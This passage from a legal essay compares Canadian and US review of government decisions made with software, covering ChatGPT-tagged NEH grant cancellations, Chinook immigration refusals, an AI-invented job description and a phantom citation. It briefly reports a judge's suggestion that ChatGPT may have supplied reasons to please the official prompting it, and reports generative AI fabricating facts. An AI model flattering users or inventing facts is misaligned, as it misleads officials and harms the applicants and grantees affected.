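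The 1936 and 1941 rulings are in some tension, because a person may have a right to a decision-maker who considers the evidence but usually can't ask whether the decision-maker did so. Later cases allow such questions in unusual circumstances, for example after a strong showing of bad faith. Otherwise American courts presume, much as Canadian ones do, that officials have done their job.

Under *Morgan*, an official could probably work from a summary written by software, since summaries by staff were allowed. The official could not adopt the software's conclusion without appraising the evidence, at least where the law requires a hearing of the kind the stockyard firms were owed. Software may also make a violation easier to prove. Wallace's lawyers could object to an examination of his thoughts, but an official's prompts to a chatbot and its answers are documents that a judge can read.

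### The humanities grants

On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled on decisions for which such documents existed. The case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, concerned the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and philosophy, had never cancelled grants on anything like this scale.

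Congress gave the agency's chair the power to award the grants, normally after a council of private citizens makes a recommendation. Panels of experts and agency staff assess each proposal before it reaches the council. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades and twice served as its acting chair, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he remembered involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

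In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants made under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". They sent the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and put the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

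Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to give an explanation in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

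ChatGPT's answers included these:

| Project | Why ChatGPT linked it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| Digitising old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
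| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It amplifies marginalised voices |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans in 1873 | The event significantly affected Black civil rights |

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. Chatbots sometimes do this, but she cited no test of whether it happened here. The prompt alone may explain many of the answers, because almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion if nobody defines those words.

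Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet with a column called "DEI Rationale". DOGE presented the lists to Michael McDonald, then the acting chair. Nobody told McDonald where the rationales had come from. He later testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he agreed they did not make sense.

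McDonald objected mildly on April 1, 2025, writing to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when its own rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name as a signature and sent them from an email account outside the agency. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

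McMahon held that the mass cancellation was unlawful on three grounds:

- **Statutory authority.** DOGE staff decided which grants to cancel, and no statute gave them any power to do so.
- **Free speech.** The government violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it associated with DEI, and because of their perceived association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** The government violated the Fifth Amendment by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.

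McMahon did not decide the grantees' argument that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, though some press reports said her judgment rested on it. Recent emergency orders of the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether trial courts like hers could hear Administrative Procedure Act claims about cancelled grants, and she could give the same relief on the other grounds.

The answer about Boston Pops concerts would have been useful evidence that the government had acted arbitrarily, but McMahon wrote that the free speech violation did not depend on whether the classifications were coherent. The government would still have lost if a more capable model, working from a careful definition of DEI, had produced a more sensible list.

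### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon scornfully compared this to the excuse of Geraldine Jones, a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who said the devil made her do it. She also mentioned the lawyers whom courts had punished for submitting fictitious AI-generated citations, who could have offered the same excuse.

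McMahon reasoned that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE staff selected the tool, wrote the prompt and set the criterion, then used the answers to justify cancelling grants. Fox had described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers identified any case in which he had reviewed a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon concluded that DOGE had adopted the rationales wholesale.

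She also had Fox's testimony, in which he agreed with ChatGPT that the Colfax Massacre documentary was related to DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He said much the same about the film on Jewish women. Given this testimony, it hardly mattered whether Fox or the software had first made the classification.

A future case may be harder if an agency asks a neutral question, the model relies on race without revealing it, and the official who accepts the answer does not know. McMahon's approach would presumably still attribute the output to the agency, which chose the tool and acted on the result. But American equal protection law generally requires either an explicit classification or a discriminatory purpose, and a claimant might be unable to prove either. McMahon noted that Fox never told ChatGPT to avoid relying on protected characteristics, though she did not need to decide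 whether that omission would have been enough by itself.

She found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions, using ChatGPT, when the power to make them belonged to someone else. She did not hold that the software had made them. If McDonald had typed the same prompt himself and cancelled the same grants, this part of the case would have been much weaker, although the free speech and equal protection problems would have remained.

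### What a signature proves

Brown and McMahon reached different results, but both treated software as something that people use and attributed the decision to people. In *Haghshenas*, that settled the question, because an officer had the legal power to decide and an officer had signed the decision. McMahon also examined which people had decided, what they had asked the software and how they had used its answers.

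The judges differed in how they treated the person whose name was on the decision. Brown cited no testimony from the officer but accepted that the officer had made the decision. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him and called his signature "a fig leaf". She pointed to his email, to DOGE's rejection of his advice and to his inability to explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not.

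Some of this reflects differences between the cases. The grantees relied mainly on constitutional rights, under which the government's real motives and criteria matter a great deal, whereas Canadian reasonableness review starts from the reasons an official gave. The facts in the grantees' case were also far more extreme. There is no sign that anyone overruled the officer in Ankara, and the notes dealt with Haghshenas's own business plan, so he might well have lost before McMahon too.

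But the main difference was evidence. The cancellation letters referred to the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT. A Canadian judge who saw only those letters might have set the decisions aside because the reasons were too thin, but could not have known that the acting chair had not made the decisions. The grantees learned this through discovery, which lets American litigants obtain documents and testimony from the other side, and after McMahon ordered the government in December 2025 to complete its record. *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), by the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, says that depositions and records from discovery revealed DOGE's role.

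McMahon's rulings show how much this changed. In 2025, before discovery, she had found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority to cancel the grants.

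## Whether the written reasons show that someone considered the case

Canadian applicants rarely get testimony and internal documents like those that exposed the humanities grant cancellations. But they can compare an officer's reasons for refusing them with what they submitted. This has become easier because the immigration department now sends officers' notes with most refusal letters. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), it began doing so for temporary residence applications in July 2025 and for permanent residence applications in May 2026.

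Applicants who rely on this comparison have done better in court than those who attack the software. Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that broad objections to automation have generally failed, while challenges to specific flaws in an officer's reasoning have succeeded more often.

### *Safarian* and *Khosravi*

A visa officer refused a study permit to Farshid Safarian, a 32-year-old Iranian industrial engineer who wanted to take an MBA at University Canada West. The officer noted that Safarian had studied an unrelated field, had held the same job for seven years, and had a letter from his employer that promised a promotion but did not mention a raise. The officer also doubted that he had enough money and described him as "single, mobile, not well established".

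In the Federal Court's *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond set aside a study permit refusal the day after the hearing. He wrote that the officer's notes were largely boilerplate, standard wording reused across many decisions. Judges repeatedly saw the same sentences in study permit cases, and the wording appeared to come from Chinook. Grammond did not object to boilerplate in itself, but the same sentence may be reasonable in one refusal and unreasonable in another. He had to be satisfied that officers had "turned their minds to the facts of the case".

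Grammond called the officer's more specific reasons "devoid of logic". He noted that people often take an MBA after a degree in another subject and some years of work. He also found it unreasonable to discount a promised promotion because the letter did not also promise a higher salary. He thought the remark about Safarian's seven years in the same job amounted to asking "why study further if you already have a job."

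At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason. Safarian's CV described his current duties in almost the same words that the employer's letter used for "the mentioned position", so the promotion might not change his work. Grammond would not consider the point because the officer had not made it, and because it was unclear which job the letter meant.

Prehar calls *Safarian* the first ruling in favour of an applicant challenging Chinook. That seems to overstate Chinook's role in the ruling, since Grammond mentioned the software once and would presumably have reached the same result if the officer had typed every word.

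Five days later, Grammond decided a similar case, the Federal Court's *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Kimia Khosravi, also from Iran, had trained as an engineer, worked in the oil and gas industry and taken an MBA. She then started guiding tours part-time and eventually left engineering for tourism. She applied to take a one-year graduate diploma in hotel and tourism management at Niagara College, and explained in her study plan that she intended to build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer answered the plan with three stock sentences:

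| Officer's objection | What Khosravi had explained | Grammond's view |
|---|---|---|
| The diploma was at a lower level than her earlier studies | She had changed careers | The change might explain the lower level, and the officer did not seem to have understood this |
| The diploma was redundant given her studies and work | She had studied other subjects and had worked in tours, not hotels | The officer needed to explain the objection, "perhaps in one sentence" |
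| The cost was unreasonable | She needed the knowledge for her hotel | This added little, and how much to spend is largely an applicant's own choice |

Grammond suspected that the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked boxes to generate matching sentences, and missed the point of the application. The notes recorded the use of "Chinook 3+". Grammond did not know whether the tool had caused this, but he warned that a decision might well be unreasonable if such a tool gave an officer a "truncated vision" of the file.

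That warning is about how officers read, unlike the complaint about boilerplate, which is about their writing. Someone who looked only at Chinook's columns and not at the documents could know a fair amount about Khosravi without learning about the hotel.

### Why attacks on the reasons succeed

Khosravi won without proving anything about the software. She relied on her study plan and the officer's notes, which the judge already had. Haghshenas and Raja, however, needed to show what had happened inside a government office.

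Challenging the reasons can also help an applicant overcome the presumption that officers have considered all the evidence, a presumption that counted against Haghshenas. It no longer holds if the reasons never mention evidence that contradicts one of the officer's central findings, and a judge may then infer that the officer did not review that evidence.

Justice Thorne of the Federal Court applied this rule in *Akbar Pour Shandiz v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026). Zahra Akbar Pour Shandiz had a law degree but managed a restaurant in her family's large business in Iran. The business had offered to make her director of operations once she completed an MBA in Toronto. An officer wrote that, given her previous studies and current career, her motivation "does not seem reasonable", and that her employer's letter did not explain in detail why she needed an international education.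 The officer's notes did not mention her six-page study plan, in which she explained how parts of the degree would help her in the new job.

The government's lawyer suggested that the plan was too vague. Thorne agreed that this would have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but refused to speculate about what the officer had been thinking.

Reasons that are easy to follow can also fail. In August 2025 the Federal Court considered a case in which an officer had refused an Afghan citizen a study permit because of human rights abuses in Afghanistan. The applicant lived in Kuwait and planned to return there. The judge found the refusal unreasonable because the officer had not addressed that evidence.

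In *Rezvani Gilkolaei*, another 2025 case, the Federal Court wrote that boilerplate may not be an adequate explanation if it overlooks significant evidence for the opposite conclusion. The same year, a student named Juárez complained that an officer had used Chinook 3+, and the court replied that this, "without more", was neither unreasonable nor unfair.

Applicants who challenge the reasons still lose if the officer has dealt with their evidence, as Haghshenas did when he challenged the reasons about his warehouse and his missing clients. Yazdani reports that in January 2026 the court also rejected an entrepreneur's claim that the reasons for refusing his work permit were inadequate. According to Prehar, the government settled many of the early cases about Chinook, so published rulings may not be typical of all challenges.

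Winning in court may not achieve much for an applicant. An officer first refused Akbar Pour Shandiz in January 2024. She went to court, the government settled and reopened her file, and a second officer refused her that September. Thorne's ruling in February 2026 entitled her to a third decision, which could be another refusal with better reasons. In Khosravi's case, one more sentence in the written reasons might have been enough to save part of the refusal.

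### The scientist and the control panels

Generative AI can easily add details to written reasons, but those details may be false. Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused her application for permanent residence because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, work Adé had never done or claimed to have done.

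The department's letter ended with a disclaimer about generative AI. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset, quotes the Toronto Star's report on it. According to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all the generated content, and the department had not used generative AI "to make or recommend a decision". The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly acknowledged using generative AI to help process an application it refused.

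Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, thought that the software had hallucinated the job description and said, "I cannot comprehend how any human being could make this decision." Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) reports that he asked the department to reconsider and that it reopened the file. The department maintained that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it.

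Vukelic is probably right about the hallucination, although nobody has published what the software produced. An officer might instead have copied the duties from somebody else's file. In either case, the officer cannot have properly checked the content, because a glance at Adé's application would have revealed the mistake.

The claim that AI did not make or recommend the decision is also weak. The department refused Adé because of those duties, so if software invented them, it supplied the factual basis for the refusal, even if an officer drew the conclusion. Lorenz, the junior officer in *Baker*, did not make the final decision either.

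The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with the department's own rules. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the department as saying that officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application. Either someone broke that rule in Adé's case, or the department does not count describing an applicant's work as part of deciding whether the work qualifies.

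A judge would not have needed to settle any of this, because a court can set aside a refusal that relies on facts missing from the file. Reopening the file gave Adé a quick remedy, but it meant that no judge examined the disclaimer. Vukelic said he would love to see what the officer saw.

### The ruling that does not exist

Adé spotted the mistake immediately because she knew what her job was. Few people would recognise an invented court ruling.

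Dezso Horvath came from Hungary and received refugee protection in Canada in 2016. Six years later, Canada's border agency learned of a Hungarian arrest warrant against him for harassment, reportedly of a former partner. Horvath said he had known nothing about the case and that his former police force in Hungary had invented the charges in retaliation. The government asked the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, to cancel his status, and it did so in December 2024.

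The Refugee Convention excludes people who committed a "serious non-political crime" before their country of refuge admitted them. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. Its member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be such a crime. The member did not name the case, and no such ruling seems to exist.

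When Horvath challenged the decision, the government's lawyer admitted that he had also noticed the problem, but called it a typo. *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026) reports that Justice Angus Grant rejected that explanation. In his ruling of November 3, 2026, Grant wrote that forgetting to cite a real case would not have mattered, and that an accurate paraphrase of settled law would not have worried him much. But the member had quoted an apparently "phantom" decision as authority on the pivotal question, and the quotation seemed to settle it.

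Grant did not know where the quotation had come from or, more importantly, what role it had played in the member's decision. He concluded that it made the decision unreasonable. He also criticised the member for ignoring Horvath's reported sentence of 180 hours of community work, and he sent the case to someone else.

Nobody alleged that the member had used AI, although chatbots are notorious for inventing precedents. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, did not believe the member had used an AI tool. Ivanyi, who had no obvious reason to defend the member, thought the mistake came from carelessness and from misunderstanding the large volume of case law that the government submitted. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which includes the tribunal, directs its members not to use AI in their adjudicative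 work, including writing decisions, though that does not prove they all comply.

The problem for Grant was that the member had relied on a nonexistent authority for a crucial point of law. He did not need to know whether the quotation came from a chatbot, a badly labelled note or a faulty memory.

The Federal Court has been more interested in the source when lawyers file invented cases. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration lawyers, and did not check its citations. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court*, the tool produced two nonexistent cases and the wrong legal test for admitting new evidence. The lawyer mentioned the tool only after the court had repeatedly asked for copies of the authorities, and the court held that this concealment justified an order for costs. A lawyer has a duty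 of candour to the court, whereas judicial review of a tribunal is mainly about whether its decision can stand.

### If software writes good reasons

All the successful challenges described above depended on a visible flaw in the reasons. Suppose instead that software had read Khosravi's study plan and written three accurate paragraphs that discussed the hotel and identified a real weakness in her finances, and that an officer had signed them. Canadian courts do not appear to have decided whether that decision would lack anything the law requires.

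One argument that something would be missing is based on what the law requires of officers. Under the immigration regulations, they grant or refuse a study permit "following an examination", and Grammond asked whether the decision-maker had considered the facts. On this view, reasons record that work, and if an officer never read the study plan, a program's good account of it does not make up for the omission.

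The rule against lawyers supplying new reasons supports this view. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) describes another ruling in which a judge refused to let the government's lawyer fill gaps in an officer's reasoning, this time about a Nepalese student. If a decision needed only a sensible justification, courts would have little reason to care who thought of it. An officer who decides to refuse someone and then asks a chatbot for reasons gets much the same help that the government's lawyer offered in *Safarian*, but at an earlier stage.

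The officer also avoids the "discipline of reasons" that the Supreme Court of Canada valued in *Vavilov*, because a program can always produce another plausible paragraph for a conclusion that the officer could not have justified alone.

Applicants might also have an argument based on the department's own words. IRCC tells them that they will receive a note "written by the officer who made the final decision". Under *Baker*, a promise about procedure can create a legitimate expectation, which a court will take into account. IRCC's description is already somewhat inaccurate for a paragraph that an officer selects in Chinook, and it would be untrue of a note that a language model wrote.

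The opposing argument is that courts judge reasons as text, together with the evidence, and do not ask how they were written. Brown held roughly this in *Haghshenas*, and the government has defended a similar position. One applicant pointed out that three entries in his file were all timestamped 4:47:48 pm and that none identified an officer, and he argued that Chinook had probably decided his case without a human. The government replied in the Federal Court that neither boilerplate nor the use of Chinook is an error if the reasons are intelligible and show a reasonable path to the decision.

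Canadian law has also never required decision-makers to write their own reasons. In *Baker*, Lorenz's notes counted as the reasons for Caden's decision. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a medical negligence case, a trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment from one side's written submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved, but held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had failed to put his mind to the issues and decide them independently.

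The comparison with government lawyers can also be answered, because they offer their reasons after the decision, when the applicant is already in court. An officer who signs a machine's draft adopts its reasons when making the decision, so the applicant can read them and respond. The American rule from *Chenery* likewise concerns the grounds an agency gave when it acted, and a draft that the agency adopted and issued would seem to satisfy it.

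Accurate, responsive reasons from a machine would be more useful to most applicants than three stock sentences from a person. Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration told New Canadian Media that it is almost beside the point whether boilerplate comes from a human or from automation if it fails the *Vavilov* standard. That is true of bad reasons, but the origin of good reasons can still matter, because an officer may have signed machine-written reasons without considering the case.

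The law probably allows an officer to use reasons drafted by software, but not as a substitute for examining the application. If the officer reads the file, reaches a conclusion, and checks that the draft is accurate and reflects that conclusion, the decision seems to meet the requirements of *Baker* and *Cojocaru*. If the officer signs without reading the file, the decision is open to the objections about delegation and fettering, however good the draft is. *Cojocaru* would not help the government much in that situation, because the judge in that case had sat through the trial.

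However, the two officers could issue identical text. Judges have been able to learn something about an officer's attention from the written reasons because it used to be difficult to write sensibly about a study plan without reading it. Zeynab Ziaie, a Toronto immigration lawyer, told the Star that a language model might answer the same prompt with a refusal letter or an acceptance. If a program can argue either side fluently, a well-argued refusal is weak evidence that anyone weighed the case, whether or not the model's explanation matches what drove its output.

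The method that worked for Safarian and Khosravi would therefore fail against an officer who approved good drafts without reading them. An applicant would need other evidence, such as how long the officer had the file open. Ziaie cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. A detailed discussion of a six-page study plan would look suspicious if an officer had produced it in under two minutes, but the applicant would first have to find out how long it took.

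## What the government must disclose about the software

The government holds the usage logs that might show how long an officer had a file open, as well as the spreadsheets, prompts and drafts that could show what the software contributed. Canadian courts still expect the applicant to prove that software affected the refusal, and the immigration department deletes some of the evidence every day. An applicant's chances therefore depend heavily on what judges order the government to disclose.

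### The spreadsheets in *Ocran*

The government first asked the Federal Court to rule on the missing records in the case of Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana. She wanted to take a two-year business diploma in Calgary, where her uncle, a taxi driver, would pay for everything. An officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused her a study permit in December 2020. The notes described her as single, mobile and not well established, the same words as in Farshid Safarian's file.

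Ocran challenged the refusal without mentioning Chinook, but the government's lawyers raised it. Officers had been preparing their notes with Chinook spreadsheets that the department did not keep, so the spreadsheets were missing from the certified tribunal record, the documents that the department must give the court. The lawyers wanted a ruling on whether this made such records deficient, and they tried to file an affidavit to supply the facts. *Canada Study Permit Litigation* (Christian, 2022) describes *Ocran* as a test case in which the department sought judicial approval for Chinook.

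The government did not get that approval. Little (2022), in *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, declined to answer its question because the parties did not disagree about the record and the government had conceded that the question was unrelated to the merits of Ocran's case. He dismissed her application on ordinary grounds and left the question about the spreadsheets for a case with "a live dispute on the facts".

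This was sensible, because a ruling would have rested on the government's account of its own software, in a case where the applicant had no reason to investigate it. But the department kept deleting the material, and more than two and a half years passed before a judge dealt with the question properly.

### What Fatemah Mehrara asked for

Mehrara's lawyers did investigate, filing Will Tao's long affidavit about the department's software and cross-examining the officer who had refused her study permit. They argued that a court cannot review a decision without seeing what the officer saw. They asked the judge to find the record incomplete and to stop presuming, in every case involving Chinook, that the officer had considered all the evidence.

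An applicant who thinks the record is incomplete would normally ask the court to order the missing documents. The court's immigration rules require the record to contain all relevant documents that the decision-maker possesses or controls. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, the applicant's lawyers did not ask for such an order because they thought it pointless to demand records that no longer existed. Battista (2024) thought asking was still the right procedure, but he considered their argument as if they had done so. None of the material they identified persuaded him.

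The officer had not produced Chinook's user manuals. Battista saw no reasonable connection between the missing manuals and the officer's ability to decide independently. Tao's affidavit also already quoted a manual.

**Risk indicators.** Mehrara's file contained none of these warnings, so they could not have influenced the refusal.

Battista found that everything in the spreadsheets was also in the database, except the officer's working notes. He saw no evidence that the spreadsheets produced statistics of their own.

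Battista held that officers' working notes are not reasons, because officers write them before deciding and do not intend them to justify the result. The notes are evidence of an officer's thoughts, which he called "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to the assessment of reasons. He added that judicial review would become "unworkable" if courts received such notes as well as the reasons.

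Battista's finding about the risk indicators was well supported, but his finding about the spreadsheets is less convincing. Tao had said he did not know whether Chinook still showed officers information about historical trends, and Battista concluded that no concern arose. But Tao had studied the software more closely than almost anyone outside government. If he could not tell what officers saw on their screens, an ordinary applicant is unlikely to be able to prove it.

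His view of working notes has merit. Judges do not publish their drafts, and an officer who writes "odd bank balance?" and then finds the explanation has done nothing wrong. But an officer is likely to leave prejudice out of the final version, which makes *Baker* an awkward precedent for his view. Mavis Baker won because she saw the notes in which Lorenz, the junior officer, revealed an apparent bias. The department sent them to her only because it had no other reasons to send. If Lorenz had typed those remarks as working notes in Chinook and Caden had then entered a neutral paragraph in the database, the remarks would have disappeared that day.

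### Why the missing records did not matter in her case

Battista determined what was relevant from Mehrara's notice of application, the document that starts a case. In it, she argued mainly that the refusal did not fit her evidence. He needed only her evidence and the officer's reasons to decide whether she was right.

The reasons failed that test. The officer had not addressed her detailed study plan or explained why taking her son to Canada would weaken her ties to Iran when her husband was staying behind. Battista quoted an earlier ruling that this logic would mean refusing everyone who travels with a family member. He set the refusal aside and sent the case to a different officer.

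Battista kept the presumption that officers consider all the evidence, but said that rebutting it should not be onerous where the evidence is important. In his view, an applicant does not need the whole file, because the reasons themselves show whether the officer analysed the relevant evidence. That is fair to someone in Mehrara's position, but it would not help an applicant if software had written a good paragraph in the refusal about evidence the officer never read.

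Battista distinguished earlier rulings that had set decisions aside because the record was incomplete. In those cases, documents that applicants had submitted were missing from the record, so nobody could be sure that the decision-maker had received them. An applicant can prove that kind of gap with a copy of what she sent, but not when the missing item is a score or summary she has never seen.

A future applicant could improve her chances of getting disclosure by complaining about the software in her notice of application. The Federal Court of Appeal says the general disclosure rule rests on the principle that courts review the record that was before the decision-maker. Canadian courts may order wider disclosure if the notice alleges bias or unfairness, though less than in an ordinary lawsuit. But an applicant has to write the notice before she sees the record, when she may have only a suspicion.

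Battista seems to have been uneasy about this. At the end of the judgment he warned that the record might not be complete in other cases, particularly where risk indicators were present. He wrote that the daily deletion of material from such software "may not reflect best practice", and that requiring officials to justify their decisions means little if nobody has "a basic understanding" of how they make them. Otchengco thinks the way Battista received the arguments will help later challenges.

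An applicant would first have to learn that her file contained a risk indicator. The officers' notes that now accompany most refusals may not reveal it. IRCC says the notes explain why it refused an application, and Moving2Canada's *refusals now include officer decision notes* reports that the department may black out parts for privacy or security. The PIE News (2025) quoted a critic who called the first examples "disappointingly brief and surface-level".

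Paul Daly, the law professor who writes Administrative Law Matters, takes *Mehrara* to mean that the government need not tell a court more about its software unless the reasons suggest that an officer used it in a way that could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. He knew of no Canadian case that had met this condition. He concludes that judicial review is not the best way to learn about government technology, and that sceptics should put more effort into access-to-information requests and changes to the law.

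Daly is probably right about learning how the systems work in general. Outsiders have used access requests to obtain a chart of the department's complexity tiers and details of its early model for China, which is more than applicants have usually learned in court. But a request cannot recover a working note the department has deleted. Nor can it set aside a refusal, so an applicant who found something would still have to persuade a judge that it mattered.

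### The "whole record" in the United States

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review "the whole record". The leading case on what this means is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Congress had barred federal money for roads through public parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis without formal findings explaining why. When residents sued, the government defended him with affidavits it had prepared for the lawsuit.

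The U.S. Supreme Court held that these were not an adequate basis for review. A judge had to examine the full record that was before Volpe when he decided. If the record did not explain the decision, the judge could question the officials involved. The Court added that where an agency has made formal findings, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before officials can be questioned.

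Lower courts have since interpreted the whole record to include everything that decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". In *Mehrara*, by contrast, relevance depended on what the applicant had alleged. Under the American rule, a risk score that an official looked at would in principle belong in the record even if the person challenging the decision had never heard of it.

In practice the agency assembles the record, and courts presume it has done so properly. The humanities grants case shows what it can take to overcome that presumption. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) produced 27 documents to explain the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants. All came from the agency, and none mentioned ChatGPT or keyword searches or showed how anyone had chosen the grants.

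The grantees already had reason to doubt this record. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, sworn statements from Michael McDonald, the acting chair, helped show that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had played an integral role. The record also lacked a shared spreadsheet officials had used for the review. On December 18, 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. Law & Crime's *'Not optional or negotiable'* (2025) quotes her as writing that the question did not end "with mere record certification".

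Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that the government had not searched in good faith. She ordered it to search the files of every agency and person involved, including emails and text messages, and to make McDonald, the two DOGE staff members and another NEH official available for questioning. She gave it until mid-January to hand over the documents and said she would not consider requests for more time.

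The government then produced about 3,700 documents. McMahon later wrote that these documents and the testimony described the use of ChatGPT for the first time. By then the grantees had been in court for eight months.

The government still withheld some of the documents. One was an email in which NEH leaders told DOGE that some grants had received no individual analysis. The government claimed attorney-client privilege over the email, although no lawyer had sent or received it. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) rejected that claim in February, along with every other objection to releasing the 96 documents still in dispute.

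One of those objections relied on the deliberative process privilege, which lets American agencies withhold the advice and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, in order to encourage frank discussion. McMahon held that the privilege did not apply to documents showing why the government had cancelled the grants, because the lawsuit was about the government's reasons and intent. After reading the disputed documents privately, she also found that some dealt only with the paperwork for decisions that officials had already made.

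These rulings depended largely on the kind of claim the grantees brought. McMahon had told the government in September 2025 that it could not confine the case to the administrative record, because the case was mainly about free speech. A plaintiff who argued only that an agency had acted arbitrarily could still ask a judge to complete the record, but would have a harder time getting testimony. The government appealed McMahon's final judgment in July 2026.

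### One refusal in two countries

In a hypothetical case, an engineer already in the country applies to extend her permission to work. A program summarises her application for the officer, leaves out a signed contract with a client, and marks her as high risk. The officer reads the summary but not the contract, and refuses her application, saying she has not shown that she has any work to do. She goes to court, and in Canada she gets the permission that immigration applicants need to proceed.

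| What she wants | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons | Refusal letter and officer's note | Written denial |
| Her application and the officer's final notes | Yes, in the tribunal record | Yes, in the administrative record |
| The program's summary and risk mark | Only if the department kept them and they are relevant to her stated complaint | In principle, if the officer considered them, but the agency may call them deliberative |
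| Prompts and training materials | Unlikely | Only if the officer considered them, or through discovery |
| A chance to question the officer | Usually only if the officer gives a sworn statement | Only in unusual cases, such as after a strong showing of bad faith |

She would have a good chance in either country, because the contract is in her file and contradicts the refusal. The judge could see this without knowing that a program had written the summary.

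Suppose the risk mark influences the officer, but the officer writes a plausible refusal that cites the applicant's finances instead. A Canadian judge would probably see only that refusal. An American judge who had the risk mark in the record could ask what it was based on, whether the law allowed the officer to consider it, and why the refusal did not mention it.

That advantage depends on the agency including the mark in the record. The engineer may not know the mark exists, and a judge will normally accept the agency's word that the record is complete. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many cases against agencies, has also held that deliberative documents are ordinarily not part of the record. An agency could argue that a program's recommendation is deliberative in the same way as a junior official's.

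Congress has also barred courts from reviewing many discretionary immigration decisions, and the whole-record rule does not help people whose cases a court cannot hear. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this bar prevented review of the government's decision to revoke its approval of a visa petition.

Someone who applies from abroad is in a worse position. American courts generally do not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. They make a narrow exception where the refusal burdens a US citizen's constitutional rights, but even then the government usually needs to give only a reason that is legitimate on its face and offered in good faith. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), a consular officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of an American citizen, citing only a statute about unlawful activity. The government explained much later that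 the officer believed he belonged to a gang. The Supreme Court held that his wife had no constitutional right to a fuller explanation.

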